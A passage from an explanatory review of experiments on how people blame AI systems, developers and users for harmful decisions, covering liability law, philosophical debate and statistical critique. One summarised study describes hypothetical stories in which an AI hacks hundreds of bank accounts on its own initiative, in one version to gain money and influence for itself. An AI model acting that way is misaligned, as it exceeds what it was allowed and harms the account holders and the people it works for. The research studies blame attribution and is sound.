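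These studies make an underreaction more credible, which is why Lima and colleagues cite them. But outrage at an act is different from blame for an actor, and the company does not clearly benefit. When Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company, participants who did not yet know of any discrimination were angrier with a company that used an algorithm than with one that used a human recruiter. Learning of the discrimination then raised outrage less for the company with the algorithm. Average outrage ended at 64.50 for that company and 60.15 for the one with the human recruiter, which is not a significant difference. In another study, participants who judged two companies side by side were slightly more lenient towards the one with the algorithm.

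Participants who read the sexist email in the 2023 experiments do not seem to have been indifferent. They found the decision far less fair and rated the developer's blame at 5.25 out of 6 on average. If blame signals a commitment to norms, they showed that commitment by blaming the people behind the machine, which is reasonable for someone who thinks a machine cannot be prejudiced. There would need to be evidence that people's own attitudes change to support the worry about normalising stereotypes, and the experiments did not measure those attitudes.

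### Shared blame and the law

Participants blamed both the developer and the user heavily in every story, so Lima and colleagues warn that a law placing all liability on one of them may clash with public expectations. They propose joint and several liability as a possible starting point, and describe it as holding several parties liable according to their respective obligations. But in law, the term usually means that the injured person can claim the full damages from any one liable party, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others. A system in which each party pays only its own share is usually called several or proportionate liability.

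The blame ratings support liability for more than one party, but they don't favour either of these systems. The two differ most when one party cannot pay. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the hospital must cover the developer's share under joint and several liability, while Taylor's family goes without that share under proportionate liability. Nobody asked participants about such a case or about damages. The ratings also aren't shares of blame, since participants rated each actor separately and could give all three a 6.

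If anything, the results suggest that the public would want the split of liability to vary, with more falling on the developer when the grounds were discriminatory and more on the hospital when a patient died. Joint and several liability could allow for this when the parties divide the compensation between themselves. Lawmakers may also have reasons not to follow public opinion too closely. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated against women applying for jobs than when an employee did, although the harm to the women was the same.

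## Whether people think a machine can be blamed

Participants' ratings of the machine varied more than their ratings of the developer or the hospital, and neither the explanation nor the ending accounted for much of that variation. Lima and colleagues conclude that people mainly disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all, which philosophers also dispute.

### Two views of blaming machines

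On one view, only beings with certain properties can deserve blame, and machines lack those properties. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a creature that behaves exactly like a moral person but feels nothing. Véliz argues that it could not be morally responsible, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain, and a being that feels nothing has no values to act on. Véliz concludes that algorithms are not responsible either, because they resemble this creature. Lima and colleagues attribute a similar argument to Steve Torrance, who holds that machines lack the sentience needed to understand harm.

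The weak point in Véliz's argument is the claim that moral understanding has to come from feeling. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that hurting others is wrong, though Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering. Véliz also writes that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is less obviously true of today's language models, which often change their answers in response to an argument. But a changed answer doesn't show that the model cares about the reason, which is what Véliz thinks matters.

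On the other view, blame is primarily a social practice, which people could extend from one another to machines. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, defends a version based on human attitudes and interactions, whereas Mark Coeckelbergh had earlier given more weight to how a machine appears to us. One point in favour of this view is that we already fine corporations, which can't feel remorse. A critic can answer that a fine may deter without expressing blame, and Tigard accepts that holding a machine responsible falls short of holding a person responsible. In a follow-up article, Tigard describes the underlying dispute as whether responsibility is a set of objective facts or a reaction to the agent.

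Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree partly with both sides. They think an AI system can't be morally responsible, because it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they also think public blame of AI helps to locate the human failure behind the harm. Confusion about how a system works points to poor transparency, and complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest that an institution handed over too much control. Outrage at a moral violation points to a breach of shared norms in how people designed, trained or deployed the system.

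Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, whose algorithm allegedly denied patients care that their physicians had approved. (UnitedHealth says that human reviewers made every coverage decision.) If patients complain that they couldn't change the algorithm's decision, Killoran and Park would have investigators look at how the insurer used the algorithm. The proposal is sensible but untested, since they leave it to later research to connect these complaints with legal outcomes. Confusion about a system might also reflect poor news coverage rather than poor design.

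### The failed autonomy test

These arguments are about whether we should blame machines, while the experiments measured whether people do. In all three studies, participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their rating of the machine blamed it less than other participants did. The difference was 0.85 points in Study 1, 1.17 in Study 2 and 1.01 in Study 3. Lima and colleagues identified these participants by searching the explanations for words such as "company" and "hospital". After reading the explanations from Study 2, they suspected that people excuse a machine when they think it can only follow its programming.

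The researchers tested this in Study 3 by having half the participants read the passage about learning without explicit rules. To check whether the passage worked, they averaged the answers to the three questions about the developer's control into one measure of perceived autonomy.

In the text of the paper, Lima and colleagues write that the passage "did not significantly increase" perceived autonomy. The test they report beside this statement gives F = 6.00, p = 0.01 and a partial eta squared of 0.01. That is a significant effect, though a tiny one. The variance table also allows an estimate in points. With 538 people in two groups of about equal size, the difference between the group means is:

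difference = √(4 × 14.12 / 538) = 0.32

Here 14.12 is the variation tied to the passage. The passage raised perceived autonomy by only about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 6, which is too little for a useful test of how autonomy affects blame. Even if the effect were large, with each extra point of autonomy adding a full point of blame for the machine, the passage would have raised blame by only 0.32 points. Study 3 had roughly a 40% chance of detecting a difference that small.

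So the experiment did not show that autonomy is irrelevant, and Lima and colleagues don't claim that it did. They suggest that people's beliefs about a machine's autonomy may be hard to change. A test using one short passage is weak evidence for that, especially since the passage also mentioned "past patient prioritization decisions", which some readers may have taken to mean that the system was copying hospital staff.

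Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the AI's autonomy much more widely. In their stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. In one version, Brown orders it to break into the accounts. In another, Brown asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the accounts. In the third, Brown only mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI sets out to gain money and influence for itself. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

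| | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the illegal means | 47 | 87 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the illegal means | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI rose by 27 points when it chose the crime, and no further when it also chose the goal. This looks like the autonomy effect that Study 3 failed to test. However, Brown orders a robbery in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second, so some of the rise may come from the absence of an obviously guilty human. A better test would keep the user equally guilty while varying how much the AI decides.

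In a companion experiment with the roles swapped, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Brown received 87 points of blame for obeying an order to hack and 94 for thinking of it independently. This increase is much smaller than the AI's, which suggests that people partly excuse a machine for following orders but expect a human to refuse. Carro and Lagnado favour this kind of explanation, though they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

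### What participants wrote

After the autonomy test failed, Lima and colleagues went back to the reasons that participants in all three studies had written for their ratings of the machine. Two of the researchers sorted these answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to more than one. Their agreement on two random samples was high (0.88 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they then divided the remaining answers between them.

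They excluded 160 people who gave incomprehensible answers, thought the decision was correct or blamed nobody in particular. For the other 993, they used regression to estimate how much each category raised or lowered blame, holding constant the other categories, the study and the version of the story.

| Category | Example | Answers | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "the AI made the judgment" | 417 | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
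| Not Machine | "blame cannot be assigned to software" | 174 | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Programming | "AI was developed by humans" | 443 | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Usage | "humans should still be reviewing the decisions" | 194 | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

For someone in Study 1 who read no explanation, the model predicts:

blame for the AI system = 3.135 + 1.765 × Machine − 1.364 × Not Machine − 1.019 × Programming + 0.098 × Usage

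Each category counts as 1 if the answer belongs to it and 0 if it doesn't. The machine's predicted blame rating is 3.135 + 1.765, or 4.9, for someone whose answer falls only under Machine. It is 3.135 − 1.364, or about 1.8, for someone whose answer falls only under Not Machine, and about 0.8 if the answer also mentions programming. The developer's predicted blame differs far less, at 4.1 for a Machine answer and 3.5 for a Not Machine answer, and the firm's hardly differs.

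The full model explains about 44% of the variation in blame for the machine (adjusted R² of 0.438). Without the four categories, it explains 3.2%. Lima and colleagues infer that people first decide whether a machine is a suitable target for blame. People who consider it suitable blame it about as much as they blame the humans, those who reject the idea blame it very little, and those who see it as a subordinate of its developer and user blame it moderately.

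### How much the reasons explain

This inference is too strong, because participants wrote their reasons to justify the ratings that those reasons are supposed to predict. Someone who has just given the machine a 0 will naturally write that nobody can blame software. The Machine category includes answers stating that "the system is to blame", which restates the rating. We would expect the reasons and ratings to match closely whether the belief produced the rating or the participant found a reason for it afterwards.

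The Machine category also mixes causal and moral blame, so a participant who wrote "the AI made the judgment" hasn't necessarily taken the social view of blame, or any side in the philosophical debate.

Two features of the analysis may exaggerate the importance of the categories. The researchers excluded people who thought the decision was correct, whose low ratings would have reflected their view of the decision rather than of machines. They also categorised only the reasons for blaming or not blaming the machine, so the same model has to use comments about the machine to predict blame for the developer and the user. It explains just 10.5% of the variation in blame for the developer and 7.7% for the user. If the researchers had categorised people's reasons for blaming developers, those categories might have predicted blame for developers as well as the existing ones predict blame for the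 machine.

The categories also did not clearly remove the effect of harm. In the full model, the patient's death still adds about 0.51 points to the machine's blame when the explanation is neutral and 0.57 when it is discriminatory, though Lima and colleagues published no significance test for either figure.

Many participants rejected, unprompted, the idea of blaming a machine, while many others readily blamed it. To find out whether people's beliefs about blaming machines drive their blame ratings, researchers could ask them about machines in general some days before showing them a story. They could also try to change those beliefs.

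*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an older set of experiments, run in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In one, 163 people read about an AI that wrongly favoured high-status people for Covid vaccines or censored important news. Some read about an anonymous program, and others about a named character with human details, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The human details raised ratings of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, and raised blame for the AI by about 0.66 points on another seven-point scale.

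This is better causal evidence than the written reasons, because participants were randomly assigned a description to read. But even those who read about Tay rated its mind below the middle of the scale. They seem to have blamed the AI more without believing that it had much of a mind, which fits poorly with the idea that people first decide whether a machine can be blamed. Familiarity with chatbots may have changed what people assume about an AI's mind since then.

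### Whether blaming the machine spares people

If blaming the machine led people to blame humans less, a firm could use its system as a scapegoat. Lima and colleagues give two accounts of whether this happens, and the two are hard to reconcile. In their discussion, they stress that people who gave Machine answers blamed developers 0.33 points more, and conclude that blaming the machine does not let developers escape blame. In their meta-analysis, they write that people who did not mention the developer or user directed blame at the machine, "mitigating" their blame for humans.

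The two statements rest on different comparisons. People who did not mention a human blamed developers and users between a quarter and a half point less than those who did, although only three of the six differences were significant. They may have had fewer criticisms of the humans, since people whose answers mentioned programming blamed developers more, and those who mentioned usage blamed users more. Once the regression controls for these differences in answers, the link between blaming the machine and blaming the developer becomes positive.

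That positive link could appear even if blame for the machine drew some blame away from developers, because some people give high ratings to everyone. Lima and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Some participants may treat the machine and its developer as one thing, or they may blame the developer as they would blame a boss for an employee's mistake.

The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. In the vaccine and censorship experiment from *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants rated each party separately, and giving the AI human details did not significantly reduce blame for anyone else. In another experiment, 101 people had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI and four human parties, and the human details lowered the company's share. But because the shares had to total 100%, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The evidence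 was also weak. In one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the expected direction, the p-values were 0.04 for the AI's rise and 0.045 for the company's fall. Both would be above 0.05 in ordinary two-tailed tests.

In the last of the three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) did find that greater blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were human or machine. Their stories involved a human and a machine acting independently, for example in medicine or on the road. Blame need not trade off this way between a machine and its developer, because a mistake by the machine can be evidence that the developer did a bad job.

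Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped proper security tests to the version of the bank story in which Brown only asks for money and the AI chooses to hack. Participants blamed the developer most, with an average score of 82, compared with 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. Without the developer, the AI had averaged 74 and Brown 50. The AI's drop was not significant, so Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces blame only for other humans. Their data don't establish this, because the test of whether Brown's blame fell by more than the AI's was not significant. The new story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. That should have raised blame for Brown, so the developer's presence may have lowered it by more than the 14 points observed.

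Working alongside an AI can even increase the responsibility people assign to a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member had caused it. They rated a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This was true even when they imagined being that team member.

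Nyilasy and colleagues found that the AI's lower perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the difference, while perceived mind did not. Perceived autonomy and perceived mind overlap, so this finding conflicts less than it seems to with the experiments that gave an AI human details. Those experiments measured perceived mind partly by asking whether the AI could plan and make intentional decisions, which is close to asking whether it acts autonomously.
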